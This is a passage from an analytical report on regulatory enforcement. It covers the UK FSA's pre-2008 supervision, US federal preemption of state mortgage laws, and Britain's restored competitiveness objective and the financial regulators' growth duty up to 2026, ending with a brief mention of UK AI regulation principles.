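But the same interviews support a different explanation. Most of the directors had believed that the financial system was becoming safer. They never explicitly discussed the possibility that banks would stop lending to one another, because they thought it so unlikely. The minutes of the board's Risk Committee fit this account. In November 2005 the committee examined six risks in detail, including the sale of unsuitable pensions and the effect of natural disasters on insurers. It considered whether markets could withstand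 a terrorist attack or avian flu, but none of the six was a bank running out of money. After the hedge fund Amaranth collapsed in 2006, the minutes recorded a suggestion that the market was "more resilient now than in the past".

The reviewers found that the team supervising RBS had largely done what its managers expected, except that it failed to confirm the bank's exact capital position at the end of March 2008. They blamed the supervisory approach itself. Politics could explain the flaws in that approach, since the competitiveness duty applied to general policies, but so could an honest mistake about how banks work.

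### Capital, conduct and faith in markets

The weakness of the international capital rules is the best reason to doubt that competitiveness caused the failures. Under Basel III, the standard regulators agreed after the crisis, a bank like RBS must hold the best-quality capital worth at least 9.5% of its risk-weighted assets in normal conditions. The reviewers estimated that RBS would have had about 2% at the end of 2007 on the same definition. Under the new standard, RBS could not have paid a dividend from 2005 onwards or bid for ABN AMRO. Regulators and central banks across the world had written the weaker rules together and thought them sophisticated, so British ministers did not have to lobby for them.

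This argument has limits, because Basel set minimum requirements and the FSA could have demanded more. The complaint about gold-plating is aimed at regulators who go beyond the minimum. The reviewers also noted that decisions about how closely to supervise are "almost entirely national in nature". Competitiveness pressure therefore had more room to influence liquidity and the intensity of supervision than to influence capital.

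The FSA's attention to conduct, meaning how firms treat their customers, is harder to interpret. Between January 2006 and July 2007 the managing director responsible for the big banks reported 229 items to the board, of which only five concerned the soundness of banks. Two of those were about the Barclays and RBS bids for ABN AMRO, and the directors discussed how to divide the work with the Dutch regulator, not whether the takeover was safe. Meanwhile the FSA required firms to document at length how they treated customers fairly, a burden that a regulator simply wanting to please the City is unlikely to have imposed.

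The scandals of earlier years are enough to explain the FSA's emphasis on conduct, but competitiveness pressure might also have made it stricter on conduct than on capital. A rule about selling pensions to British savers applies to any firm that wants them as customers, wherever it is based. A higher capital requirement applies to a British bank's entire international business, where its foreign rivals may not face the same requirement.

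Other decisions reflected a trust in firms that had little to do with competition from other financial centres. The law required senior bankers to obtain the FSA's approval before taking up their posts. According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the FSA received about 51,700 applications for approved posts from December 2001 to 2009, investigated 616 in detail and refused four. Applicants withdrew another 75. Officials had concentrated on applicants' honesty and left employers to judge their competence, after a long debate in which, Sants said, the industry had been "very, very clear" that competence was its own business. The industry seems to have persuaded or captured the regulator without needing to threaten to move to New York.

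Investors shared the FSA's confidence. The price of insuring against a bank's default, which should rise with the risk, fell to roughly an all-time low around June 2007. In April 2006 the IMF wrote that spreading credit risk among more investors had made the financial system more resilient.

In the threshold test, an enforcer's beliefs alone can stop it from acting. Under the clear rule in the earlier example, the expected benefit was 8 and the cost 2. If officials come to believe that modern finance has made the harm only a fifth as serious, the expected benefit falls to 1.6. This is below the cost, so the enforcer does nothing even if no minister would object.

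### Other countries' regulators

Comparisons with other countries help to separate these explanations. American examiners worked in much larger teams and inspected banks down to individual loan files, but Turner judged that this had prevented failures no better than the FSA's approach. The American agencies had no clause like the one in the 2000 Act, although the United States also faced competitiveness pressure, since New York's politicians were using London's success to argue for looser rules.

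Canada's experience is the hardest to reconcile with blaming the British clause. Canadian law also required the bank supervisor to consider the need of financial institutions to compete effectively, and the supervisor had far fewer staff per bank than its American counterparts. Yet Canada came through the crisis relatively well. Turner suggested that two firm rules might explain this: a leverage ratio that limited how much banks could borrow against their capital, and a requirement that buyers who put down less than 20% of a home's price have government-backed mortgage insurance. He estimated that subprime loans made up only 2.5% of the Canadian market, compared with around 20% of new American mortgages at the peak in 2006.

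Writing in March 2009, Turner also gave Spain as an example of intensive supervision and relative success, crediting a rule that made banks set aside reserves in good years. But in 2012 Spain asked its European partners for money to rescue its banks.

Ireland is better evidence against competitiveness mandates. From 2003 its central bank had a statutory objective to promote the development of the financial services industry, as long as this did not harm stability. This was stronger than the FSA's duty to have regard to competitiveness. The Irish government had to guarantee the debts of its main banks in September 2008. But Ireland also had an enormous property boom, which would have tested any supervisor. Australia's supervisor had to balance safety against efficiency and competition, and it became tougher after the insurer HIH collapsed in 2001. No large Australian bank failed in 2008, although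 the government guaranteed deposits and some bank borrowing.

| Country | Competition or industry growth in the bank supervisor's mandate | Supervision before the crisis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Had to consider the country's competitive position | Few staff, trust in managers | Large rescues |
| Ireland | Had to promote the industry, subject to stability | Deferential to banks | State guarantee and large rescues |
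| United States | No comparable clause | Many examiners, often resident | Failures and large rescues |
| Canada | Had to consider banks' need to compete | Few staff, firm limits on leverage | No large failure |
| Australia | Had to balance safety with efficiency and competition | Tougher after 2001 | No large failure |

A comparison of five countries with different housing markets and banking systems can't prove much about causes. It does show that a clause of this kind was neither necessary for failure, since the United States had failures without one, nor sufficient for it, since Canada had one and avoided failure. Discussions of the FSA often merge the question of whether competitiveness pressure kept British supervision light with the question of whether heavier supervision would have saved RBS. The American case suggests that the pressure may have had this effect even if heavier supervision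 of the American kind would not have saved the bank.

### Did the FSA gain by blaming politicians?

The FSA had an interest in an explanation that spread the blame. In his foreword to the RBS report, Turner explained that the law did not punish a bank's directors for a bad commercial judgement that was within reasonable bounds at the time. Euromoney's *FSA exonerates RBS executives and itself* pointed out that the FSA could apply the same logic to its own staff, who on this account had followed the orthodoxy of the time "with such integrity". The magazine questioned whether a regulator should deliver the final judgement on its own conduct.

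The ministers quoted in the report, all Labour, had left office by December 2011, so the FSA risked little by criticising them. But Turner had complained to MPs of political pressure while Labour was still in government. He had also joined the FSA in September 2008 and had no earlier decisions of his own to defend. In Prospect's *Adair Turner the interview*, he claimed that the FSA had been more willing than any other institution in the world to admit its mistakes.

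The report's main evidence was a letter in which the FSA's own chairman boasted of assigning six people to HSBC. The letter embarrassed the FSA at least as much as the politicians, and a regulator trying only to shift blame to Blair would not have chosen it. Two outside advisers, Bill Knight and Sir David Walker, examined drafts of the report after discussions between the FSA and the Treasury Committee. King, who was not responsible for the FSA, gave MPs much the same account of how banks and politicians would have resisted.

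The FSA's self-interest is more likely to have affected how much weight its report gave to political pressure than its claim that the pressure existed. The report's chapter on supervision cites speeches, the letter and interviews about general policy, but no case of a minister asking the FSA to go easier on RBS.

### The clause, the pressure and the shared belief

The claim that the clause itself softened supervision has the least support. The best evidence for it is Turner's remark that competitiveness had been "defined as an aim". But the FSA began to reform its liquidity policy in 2007, reviewed its capital requirements in spring 2008 and later added 280 staff, all with the clause still in force.

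Political pressure is much better documented. McCarthy's letter and the board's view that gold-plating was politically unacceptable are evidence of it. The pressure probably helped keep supervision light and made stricter options harder to raise. It is less likely to have made supervision light in the first place, since the teams were already small before the speeches of 2005. Few people inside the regulator were arguing for strictness anyway, given that the supervisors had dropped their own idea of capping RBS's commercial lending.

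The evidence best supports the third claim, that ministers and regulators shared a belief that modern banks could largely look after themselves. That belief accounts for the weak capital rules, the low priority given to liquidity and the failures in countries without the British clause. It also explains why competitiveness seemed such a good argument for light supervision, which would attract business with almost no downside if banks were safe. It does not fully explain why British supervisory teams were so much smaller than American ones, since Americans also trusted markets. Competitive pressure may account for part of that gap, although Canada's small teams suggest that national habits of supervision mattered too.

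After 2007, the FSA's supervisors lost their faith in self-correcting markets and became stricter, while firms went on complaining about competitiveness. But politicians had stopped asking for a light touch at about the same time, so the effects of belief and political pressure on the FSA's supervision can't be separated cleanly.

In July 2012 the House of Lords was about to consider whether the new bank regulator should have regard to promoting the City's competitive position. Turner, at least, said that a regulator should not have that responsibility, according to Corporate Law and Governance (2012).

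## US federal preemption of state mortgage enforcement, 2003 to 2010

The FSA had the legal power to be stricter with British banks but rarely used it. In the United States over the same years, state officials tried to act against mortgage lenders, but the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) stopped them. The OCC charters and supervises national banks. Other banks take their charters from a state, and a bank may switch between the two kinds of charter. Federal and state regulators can therefore lose business to each other, much as London and New York could.

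### State laws against predatory lending

Congress restricted the most expensive mortgages in 1994, but it set the price thresholds so high that hardly any loan made between 2002 and 2006 reached them. North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory lending in 1999. By the end of 2007, 25 states and the District of Columbia had laws modeled on the federal one, but *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) counted eight of these that covered no more loans than the federal law. The stronger laws restricted terms such as prepayment penalties, which charge borrowers for paying off a loan early and so make it expensive to get out of a bad one. Enforcers can often prove a breach of such a rule from the loan contract.

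Lenders worried about their liability. In an abstract on Public Citizen's consumer law blog, the law professors Kathleen Engel and Patricia McCoy describe a "full-scale attack" on the state and local laws, in which preemption was the lenders' most potent argument.

### The OCC's rules of January 2004

On 5 August 2003, responding to an inquiry from National City Bank, the OCC ruled that Georgia's lending law did not apply to the bank or its subsidiaries, including the subprime lender First Franklin. The same day it proposed a similar exemption for every national bank. The OCC (2004) published the final rule on 13 January 2004, effective 12 February. Under the rule, national banks did not have to follow state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" their ability to fully exercise their lending powers, including laws on licensing, disclosure and the terms of credit. General state laws, such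 as those on contracts, crime, taxes and zoning, still applied if they affected lending only incidentally.

The OCC's test was broad, since almost any rule about loans puts a condition on lending. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Supreme Court had accepted that states could regulate national banks when doing so did not "prevent or significantly interfere with" the banks' exercise of their powers. The OCC maintained that its wording only summarized the tests the Court had used over the years. Consumer groups had complained that similar wording in the proposal made preemption easier, and state officials denied that the OCC had the authority to adopt it.

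A companion rule on enforcement gave the OCC sole "visitorial" power over national banks' authorised activities, meaning the right to inspect and supervise them. The OCC said that states could not get around this by going to court, so a state might have a valid law that applied to a national bank but no way to enforce it.

The OCC's main reason for preemption was that banks now operated nationwide and needed uniform rules. It cited banks' estimates of the burden of state laws: $44 million for six banks to start complying with a California rule on minimum-payment warnings, $7.1 million for one bank to send annual statements to credit card customers, and 250 days of programming to adapt a single computer system to anti-predatory lending laws in three states and the District of Columbia. Only the last estimate concerned anti-predatory lending laws, which were at the centre of the dispute. The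 OCC had a better argument from Georgia, where investors had stopped buying certain mortgages and many lenders had stopped making them after the state passed its anti-predatory lending law.

The OCC also had competing charters in mind. In its announcement, it described the rule as establishing "symmetry" with federally chartered savings institutions, or thrifts, which their own regulator had exempted from state lending laws in 1996. This was competitiveness pressure within a single country, since a charter loses appeal if another comes with fewer rules.

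The OCC received no appropriation from Congress and supported itself on fees from the banks it supervised, so its fee income rose when a large bank took a national charter. JP Morgan Chase and HSBC both did so in 2004. Ding and colleagues warned that preemption might make regulators unwilling to impose proper standards, because banks could play one regulator against another.

There is no direct evidence that fees motivated the rule. The OCC had claimed the power to preempt state law for decades, and a federal appeals court had upheld its use of that power on adjustable-rate mortgages in 1983. The agency could have issued the same rule out of conviction. But an agency that believes in uniform national rules has little reason to question that belief if it also collects more fees when banks choose national charters.

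### What replaced the state laws

To protect borrowers, the OCC barred national banks from making consumer loans based predominantly on what the bank could recover by seizing the home, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. It also applied the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. But a bank could judge ability to repay by "any reasonable method", and the OCC acknowledged that it had no authority to define particular practices as unfair by regulation. National banks were now subject to broader federal principles instead of state rules about specific loan terms, and only the OCC could enforce those principles as their supervisor.

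State officials doubted that the OCC would protect consumers adequately. The OCC pointed to its record, especially a 2000 case in which Providian National Bank had to pay consumers more than $300 million. But Providian was a credit card lender, and so were the next five banks on the OCC's list. The only home-loan case it described under the ban on unfair practices returned just over $100,000 to at least 30 borrowers from a Texas bank.

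The OCC gave a fair explanation for this record, saying it had little evidence of predatory lending by national banks. All 50 state attorneys general had conceded that most complaints and state enforcement actions over mortgages had not involved banks, but they added that most major subprime lenders by then belonged to companies that also owned banks.

### The enforcers go to court

In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, wrote to several national banks asking for lending data instead of issuing subpoenas. According to Howe's *Opinion Recap*, public data had led Spitzer to believe the banks made a disproportionate number of high-interest loans to minority borrowers. (Howe's law firm had filed a brief on the state's side.) Spitzer was investigating under New York's fair-lending law, which forbids discrimination. The dispute was about who could enforce that law against a national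 bank.

The OCC and the Clearing House Association, a bank trade group, sued to stop him and obtained an injunction. The district court and the appeals court both sided with the OCC, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *New Exposure for Banks to State AG Investigations*.

Michigan's banking commissioner, Linda Watters, had meanwhile tried to make Wachovia's mortgage subsidiary comply with the state's licensing law. Because the subsidiary was a separate, state-chartered company, Michigan had reason to think it could supervise it. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank*, decided in April 2007, the Supreme Court ruled against Michigan by five votes to three. The majority held that a national bank could lend through a subsidiary on the same terms as it could lend directly, and that states could not require the subsidiary to register or submit to their supervision (summarized in WilmerHale's *Supreme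 Court Holds Federal Law Preempts State Regulation of National Bank Operating Subsidiaries*). A national bank could therefore remove an independent mortgage company from state supervision by buying it.

New York's case reached the Supreme Court in 2009, after Andrew Cuomo had succeeded Spitzer. In *Cuomo v. The Clearing House Association*, the Court ruled five to four that the OCC had exceeded its authority. Courthouse News quotes Justice Scalia as writing that visitorial powers and the power to enforce the law are "two different things". He wrote that the National Bank Act reserved only the first to the OCC. States had enforced their banking laws against national banks for at least 85 years.

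The decision allowed state attorneys general to sue national banks under state laws that federal law had not displaced. It did not allow them to issue their own subpoenas, because the Court counted that as supervision. For an office with a limited budget, a subpoena is a cheap way to find out whether it has a case. Without one, an attorney general has to file suit based on public data and complaints, and can demand the bank's records only afterwards, through the court. When the office applies the threshold test to decide whether to start a case, the cost is therefore higher and the chance of winning lower. The ruling also did not revive the predatory-lending laws that the other 2004 rule had displaced.

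Lawyers would have struggled to predict these results. Only Justices Stevens and Scalia sided with the states in both cases, and only Justices Kennedy and Alito sided with the OCC in both.

### Loans made after preemption

The 2004 rule was unusually easy to study because it exempted one group of lenders from certain state laws on a known date. Ding and colleagues matched securitised nonprime mortgages to records showing who regulated each lender. Their final sample included about 1.1 million loans made between 2002 and 2006. They compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, which remained subject to state law throughout. They counted a loan as in default if it fell 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

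Their clearest result concerned fixed-rate refinancing. Before the rule, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 0.653 times as high in states with a strong law as in states without one. After the rule the ratio was about 0.86, an increase by a factor of about 1.32. Some of this increase reflected a general decline in lending standards, so the researchers divided it by the corresponding change for the independent companies, about 1.10. This left a factor of 1.20, so they estimated that preemption raised the odds of default by 20%.

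For adjustable-rate refinancing, the same calculation gave 1.012 for loans made in 2004 and 0.998 for those made in 2005 and 2006, which is almost no effect. For home purchase loans, the national banks did about as well as the independents or slightly better. The researchers suggested that state laws had restricted purchase loans less, so preemption removed less protection.

The pattern changed in the journal version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (2012), where the results were most robust for adjustable-rate refinance loans. Both versions support the claim that preemption made some loans riskier, but the 20% figure deserves little weight. The sample also left out loans that banks kept on their own books and loans that ended in payoff or foreclosure before December 2006.

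*Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) compares loan terms across lenders within the same county and month, to separate what banks offered from what borrowers wanted. After the rule, national banks in states with predatory-lending laws were about 14% more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty, in a sample where about 30% of loans had one. Their borrowers' credit scores were 40 points lower on average.

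By loosening restrictions on national banks, the rule also put pressure on lenders it did not cover. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors became 7% more likely to make adjustable-rate loans and 4% to 5% more likely to make interest-only ones, which state laws did not directly restrict. The researchers found no such change where national banks had a small share.

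This spillover creates a problem for Ding and colleagues' method, which used the independent companies to estimate what would have happened without preemption. If preemption had pushed the independents towards riskier loans too, the method would understate preemption's effect. *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, the later journal version of the work on competition, instead compared national banks in states with such laws to national banks in states without them, and still found an increase in prepayment penalties.

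This evidence does not establish preemption as a main cause of the subprime crisis. National banks' loans defaulted less often than independent lenders' loans in every category that Ding and colleagues examined, both before and after the rule. In states with strong laws, lenders exempt from those laws made 16% of high-cost loans in 2004 and 46% in 2007. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, reports that national banks' share of subprime lending in states that had been stricter rose from 9% to 20% between 2004 and 2007. Part of the increase must have occurred because many independent lenders failed in 2007, leaving the banks with a larger share of a shrinking market.

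### Were the states stricter?

Agarwal and colleagues compared rotating bank examiners and found the federal supervisors stricter, which seems to point the other way. Di Maggio and colleagues cited this finding to argue that banks had a reason to prefer state supervision, so switching between regulators would, if anything, hide some of the effect their study was measuring.

The two findings are compatible. The rotating examiners inspected state-chartered banks, and the federal ones came from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, not the OCC. They were also judging whether banks were sound, while the lending laws protected customers, and a loan with a heavy prepayment penalty can be good for the bank and bad for the customer. The lenient state officials worked for banking departments, which rely on fees from banks as the OCC does, while attorneys general do not.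 The evidence fits the idea that leniency depends on an agency's funding at least as well as the idea that it depends on whether the agency is federal or state, though neither set of studies was designed to test this.

### The Dodd-Frank Act

Congress narrowed preemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, and most of the relevant provisions took effect a year later. A state consumer financial law is now preempted only if it discriminates against national banks, prevents or significantly interferes with the exercise of their powers, or is preempted by another federal law. The second test comes from the *Barnett* case, which the Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law* also treats as the source of the standard. The OCC must decide case by case, on substantial evidence, and can no longer preempt whole categories of consumer law under a standard it wrote itself. Congress also ended preemption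 for banks' subsidiaries, reversing *Watters*, and wrote the result of *Cuomo* into the statute.

| What a state could do | Under the 2004 rules | After *Cuomo* (2009) | Under Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| License and inspect a national bank's mortgage subsidiary | No | No | Yes |
| Apply its predatory-lending law to the bank | No | No | Yes, unless the law fails the narrower test |
| Sue the bank under a state law that still applied | No | Yes | Yes |
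| Issue its own subpoena for the bank's lending records | No | No | No |

Ding and colleagues had recommended floor preemption, under which federal law sets a minimum and states may be stricter. Dodd-Frank came close to this for consumer lending but still preempted state laws that significantly interfered with a national bank's business.

### Actual and threatened preemption

Once preemption takes legal effect, an enforcer's willingness to act makes no difference. The chance of winning is zero, so no case passes the threshold test, even if bringing it would do the enforcer no political harm. The absence of state predatory-lending cases against national banks between 2004 and 2010 is therefore not evidence of how willing states were to enforce their laws. Spitzer and Watters were plainly willing, and Spitzer stopped only when a court ordered him to.

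A threat of preemption leaves a state's power in place but makes it less useful. Before February 2004, some banks told the OCC that they obeyed state laws they believed to be preempted, because they wanted to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Others may have acted as though state laws had already been preempted. After North Carolina passed its law in 1999, subprime lending there shifted from non-banks to banks, and researchers cited by Ding and colleagues surmised that banks expected federal law to eventually override the state's. If they were right, measuring from 2004 misses the part of preemption's effect that came earlier.

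There is much less evidence about how the threat affected enforcers. No document shows a state dropping a mortgage case because it expected the OCC to intervene, and New York opened its inquiry a year after the OCC announced that states had no such power. But New York had a large office and an ambitious attorney general, who won the governorship in 2006. A smaller office that quietly decided against an investigation would have left no lawsuit as evidence. The same problem arises with federal attempts since 2025 to override state AI laws, where an enforcer who still has the power may decide not to use it.

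An enforcer can also recover more easily from a threat than from preemption. Once a threat passes, the office can open its case immediately. New York needed four years of litigation to regain the right to sue, and by June 2009 the subprime market that Spitzer had set out to investigate had collapsed.

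## Britain removes and restores a competitiveness objective, 2012 to 2026

After the financial crisis, Congress narrowed preemption, while Parliament in 2012 abolished the FSA and with it the duty to consider Britain's competitive position. In 2023 Parliament gave the FSA's successors a stronger duty of the same kind, and since late 2024 ministers have pressed them to act on it.

### The Financial Services Act 2012

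In July 2010, two months after taking office, the UK's coalition government published plans for a new bank regulator. It saw a strong argument that regulators had failed partly through "excessive concern for competitiveness leading to a generalised acceptance of a 'light-touch' orthodoxy". It asked the public whether the new regulator should still have to consider how its actions affected competitiveness and innovation. The FSA's board reached a similar view of competitiveness pressure only 17 months later, in its report on RBS.

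The *Financial Services Act 2012* split the FSA's work in two. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, was given the general objective of promoting the "safety and soundness" of the firms it authorised, which included banks and insurers. The rest of the FSA became the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had to protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition in the interests of consumers. Competition here means firms competing for customers within Britain. A regulator can promote it by being strict with a dominant bank, and the bank might well argue that this harms Britain's competitiveness abroad.

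Both regulators still had a list of matters to consider, but Parliament had replaced the country's competitive position and innovation with "sustainable growth" in the economy. From April 2013, a bank that objected to a capital rule could still cite growth or the principle that burdens should be proportionate, but it could no longer cite a clause on competitiveness.

### The secondary objective of 2023

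Brexit reopened the question, because British regulators would take over much of the rule-making that EU institutions had done. Ministers and the industry argued that bodies with so much power should be accountable for their effect on the economy. In June 2022 the House of Commons Treasury Committee supported a secondary objective to promote long-term economic growth. The committee thought this wording would guard against pressure on regulators to give up resilience for competitiveness. Parliament went further and added competitiveness to the objective, listing it before growth.

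| Act | What the regulator must do | The subject of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Have regard to it | The desirability of maintaining the UK's competitive position |
| 2012 | Have regard to it | The desirability of sustainable growth in the UK economy |
| 2023 | Advance it as a secondary objective, so far as reasonably possible | The UK's ability to compete internationally, above all in finance, and longer-term economic growth |

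The 2023 wording is the strongest of the three. Suppose the FCA can protect customers equally well with either of two disclosure rules, one of which costs firms twice as much. Under the 2000 Act, the FSA could have considered the effect on London and still chosen the expensive rule. The FCA now has to choose the cheaper one if reasonably possible. But it may choose the expensive rule if that rule protects customers better, because consumer protection ranks higher.

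This ranking is a weaker safeguard than it looks because the primary objectives are imprecise. The FCA must secure "an appropriate degree of protection for consumers", and the PRA does not have to prevent every firm failure. Someone has to decide how much protection is appropriate or how much risk of failure is tolerable, and the secondary objective gives firms a legal argument for less protection or more risk.

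Like the 2000 clause, the 2023 duty applies only to rules, guidance and general policy, not to individual cases. It is also subject to alignment with international standards, so the PRA could not rely on it to undercut an agreed minimum for bank capital. The alignment condition would not have strengthened the FSA's liquidity rule, because there was no global standard to align with. It also does not stop firms from complaining about gold-plating.

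The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* also required each regulator to make two reports to the Treasury on how it had complied with the competitiveness objective. The FSA had reported to the Treasury on its competitiveness duty every year, but only as one of the seven matters it had to consider. On the day the Act became law, a senior FCA official welcomed the objective in a speech, *Innovation and regulation in financial services can drive the UK's economic growth* (Mills, 2023).

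### Arguments over the objective

Finance produces a little under a tenth of British output, and borrowers and savers ultimately pay for much of its compliance work, so rules that needlessly raise its costs affect many people who never deal with the City. Supporters of the objective also use a version of Blair's argument about the one-sided bet. They say a regulator judged only on failures has little reason to remove a useless rule, and that a growth objective gives it one and lets Parliament question it on growth as well as failures.

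The 2012 Act had already told regulators to consider the impact of regulation on growth. *Regulating for growth*, from the City of London's promotional body, The Global City, therefore overstated the objective's novelty when it claimed that the 2023 Act had given them licence to do so "for the first time".

Opponents reply that sound regulation attracts business. They argue that depositors, investors and foreign firms use London partly because they trust it, and that the rescues of 2008 cost far more than light supervision had earned. The FCA partly accepts this argument, and counts trust and market stability among the ways it supports growth. If the argument is right, a regulator that pursues its primary objectives well already serves competitiveness.

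The reply works better for the regulatory system as a whole than for each rule. Firms do not move to London because two regulators request the same data in different formats, and removing such duplication could help growth without reducing safety. The disagreement is about whether regulators under pressure can tell wasteful rules from protective ones, and the FSA's record on liquidity suggests that they sometimes cannot.

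Reporting may tilt the balance further towards competitiveness, because the FCA can count the licences it issues faster and the forms it abolishes but not the bank failures its rules prevented. Its *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective report 2023/24* (2024) and the report that followed therefore describe work that is easier to demonstrate than prudence.

The banks wanted more accountability of this kind. UK Finance (2025), the trade association that absorbed the BBA, told a House of Lords inquiry that the government should appoint a "Competitiveness Champion" to assess independently how the 2023 Act was working. *Growing pains*, the report the Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee published that June, criticised a risk-averse culture at the regulators, slow authorisations and uncertainty about rules. The peers' main complaint was that the regulators had not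 changed enough, whereas MPs in 2022 had worried that the objective might weaken standards.

### Pressure on the regulators since late 2024

In late December 2024 ministers asked the main regulators for ideas to support growth. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, replied in mid-January with a list of rules he could relax. Unlike McCarthy, who had reassured a prime minister that his agency did little, Rathi also asked the government to accept in advance that more risk-taking would mean some failures, so that ministers would share the blame.

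Ministers pushed out the CMA's chair within a week of that reply. No public document shows that the dismissal changed a decision at the FCA or the PRA, though their leaders almost certainly knew about it.

The FCA's clearest retreat was over publicizing its investigations. It had named firms under investigation only in exceptional circumstances, but in February 2024 it proposed to announce more investigations, and name the firms, whenever it judged this to be in the public interest. The industry, the Conservative Chancellor at the time and later the Lords committee objected strongly, and in March 2025 the FCA dropped the plan for regulated firms.

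Besides competitiveness, critics objected that announcing an investigation could drive away a firm's customers even if the investigation later found nothing. But the retreat removed a benefit of enforcement. A public investigation warns customers and other firms years before a verdict, which makes opening a case more valuable (the B in the threshold test) even if the regulator never wins a fine.

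In her Mansion House speech of July 2025, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said that in too many areas regulation was like a boot on the neck of business. The speech accompanied the "Leeds Reforms" and a ten-year strategy for finance, which, according to Mondaq's *From Resignation To Renewal* (2026), aimed to make Britain the top destination for financial companies by 2035.

Bank capital rules changed as well. In January 2025 the PRA postponed Britain's version of the latest Basel standards by a year, to January 2027, because American plans were unclear. The delay was understandable, but it shows that international standards are a weak floor when a major country is slow to adopt them. In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the banking system's Tier 1 capital, the loss-absorbing funds that banks must hold, from about 14% to 13% of risk-weighted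 assets. For a bank with £300 billion of such assets, one percentage point is £3 billion. The committee based the change on its own reassessment of the risks, so the timing alone does not show that pressure caused it.

In April 2026 HM Treasury announced in *Chancellor rallies retail banks behind her economic plan* (2026) that the government and the regulators were working to halve the burdens of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes senior people in financial firms personally accountable. The regime had replaced the approvals system under which the FSA refused almost nobody. In May ministers introduced a Financial Services and Markets Bill, and HM Treasury promised quicker decisions, lighter administration and better consumer redress in *Boost for Britain’s financial services and greater protections for consumers*.

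The bill would also loosen ring-fencing, a post-crisis reform that separates high-street banking from riskier investment banking. Mondaq's *Mansion House 2026 Speech* (2026) describes a "Growth Allowance" that would let ring-fenced banks carry out otherwise prohibited activities worth up to 10% of their credit-risk-weighted assets.

As in 2006, the main opposition party wanted less regulation. Norman and Alencar (2026) reported in *Badenoch bids to wield axe on financial crisis banking regulation* that the Conservative leader had promised in June 2026 to cut post-crisis banking rules. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, and Reeves left the Treasury, but the programme continued. In October the PRA's new head, Katharine Braddick, set out plans that Norman (2026) called a £2bn regulatory shake-up in *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul*.

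### Enforcement by the numbers

These changes mostly concern rules, which is a separate issue from whether the FCA has become less willing to enforce them. Its enforcement figures for the year to March 2026 do not show a collapse. The table combines figures from Mondaq's *FCA* (2026) and Solicitors Journal's *FCA's enforcement focuses on financial crime* (2026).

| FCA enforcement | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
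|---|---|---|
| Open operations at the end of March | 130 | 127 |
| Outcomes | 42 | 47 |
| Criminal convictions | 5 | 17 |
| Change in new operations opened | | Up more than 40% |

The FCA also imposed more than £129 million in fines in 2025/26. Annual totals are a poor measure of its willingness to enforce, because a few large cases dominate them. By calendar year, fines fell from about £568 million in 2021 to £53 million in 2023, then rose to £176 million in 2024.

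The mix of cases is more informative than the totals. Of the 127 open operations, 96 concerned financial crime, and 56 of those were about fraud. Pursuing fraud carries almost no political risk, since ministers don't defend fraudsters and honest firms welcome their removal. The FCA could therefore open more fraud cases while becoming more hesitant with large international banks. Only 18 operations concerned firms' own controls against financial crime, where a large bank is more likely to be the target. However, the mix is hard to compare over time because the FCA has merged some older categories into the financial crime total.

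Fraud enforcement has not grown in every area. The FCA opened one mortgage fraud investigation in 2025, compared with three or four a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Solicitors Journal's *FCA investigates mortgage fraud at low* (2026). Thirdfort, a software company that sells identity checks, obtained the figures and stands to benefit if the problem looks neglected. The numbers are too small to establish a trend.

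The FCA has its own explanation for its smaller caseload. In February 2024, when it proposed naming firms, it announced that it would concentrate on fewer cases, finish them faster and close those that were making no progress. It had previously opened some investigations as a "diagnostic tool", to find out whether anything was wrong. Imogen Makin of the law firm WilmerHale told Solicitors Journal that moving away from this practice "should not be mistaken for inertia".

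The timing supports the FCA, because it chose this strategy almost a year before ministers removed the CMA's chair. But Parliament had already passed the competitiveness objective when the FCA made that choice. The FCA also dropped publicity, the half of the 2024 plan that firms disliked.

The strategy is also hard to tell apart from caution, because an enforcer that wants better evidence before opening a case behaves much like one that fears the political consequences of losing. Mondaq reports that newer cases are moving faster while complex ones still take several years. Speed does not settle the matter, since an agency can shorten its average by working better or by avoiding difficult cases.

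The FCA has moved some of its work from enforcement to supervision, most clearly under the Consumer Duty, a principles-based rule that requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Mondaq's *FCA Enforcement Watch 2* reports 11 open investigations under the Duty, up from six in January 2026, alongside 382 supervisory interventions in the last financial year. Some interventions stopped firms from taking new customers until they had fixed a problem, which can harm a firm more than a fine. The FSA had also preferred letters to enforcement, but it had too few people supervising the largest banks to know whether the letters worked.

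The record fits the FCA's account better than it fits a general decline in its willingness to enforce. It leaves open whether the FCA has become more reluctant to act against the largest firms, which can most easily threaten to move.

### AI principles and the growth duty

Britain has mostly asked its existing regulators to deal with AI. A government white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles:

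- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Each regulator applies them within its own field using its existing powers. For example, the Health and Safety Executive covers machinery at work, and the FCA covers a bank's lending software.

Many of these regulators also have a growth duty under section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015, which requires them to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth, and in particular to the importance of acting only when action is needed and proportionate. Ministers extended the duty to the communications regulator, Ofcom, in 2024. The duty is weaker than the FCA's and PRA's secondary objective, but it covers regulatory functions generally, including enforcement, whereas the financial regulators' objective covers only general policy.

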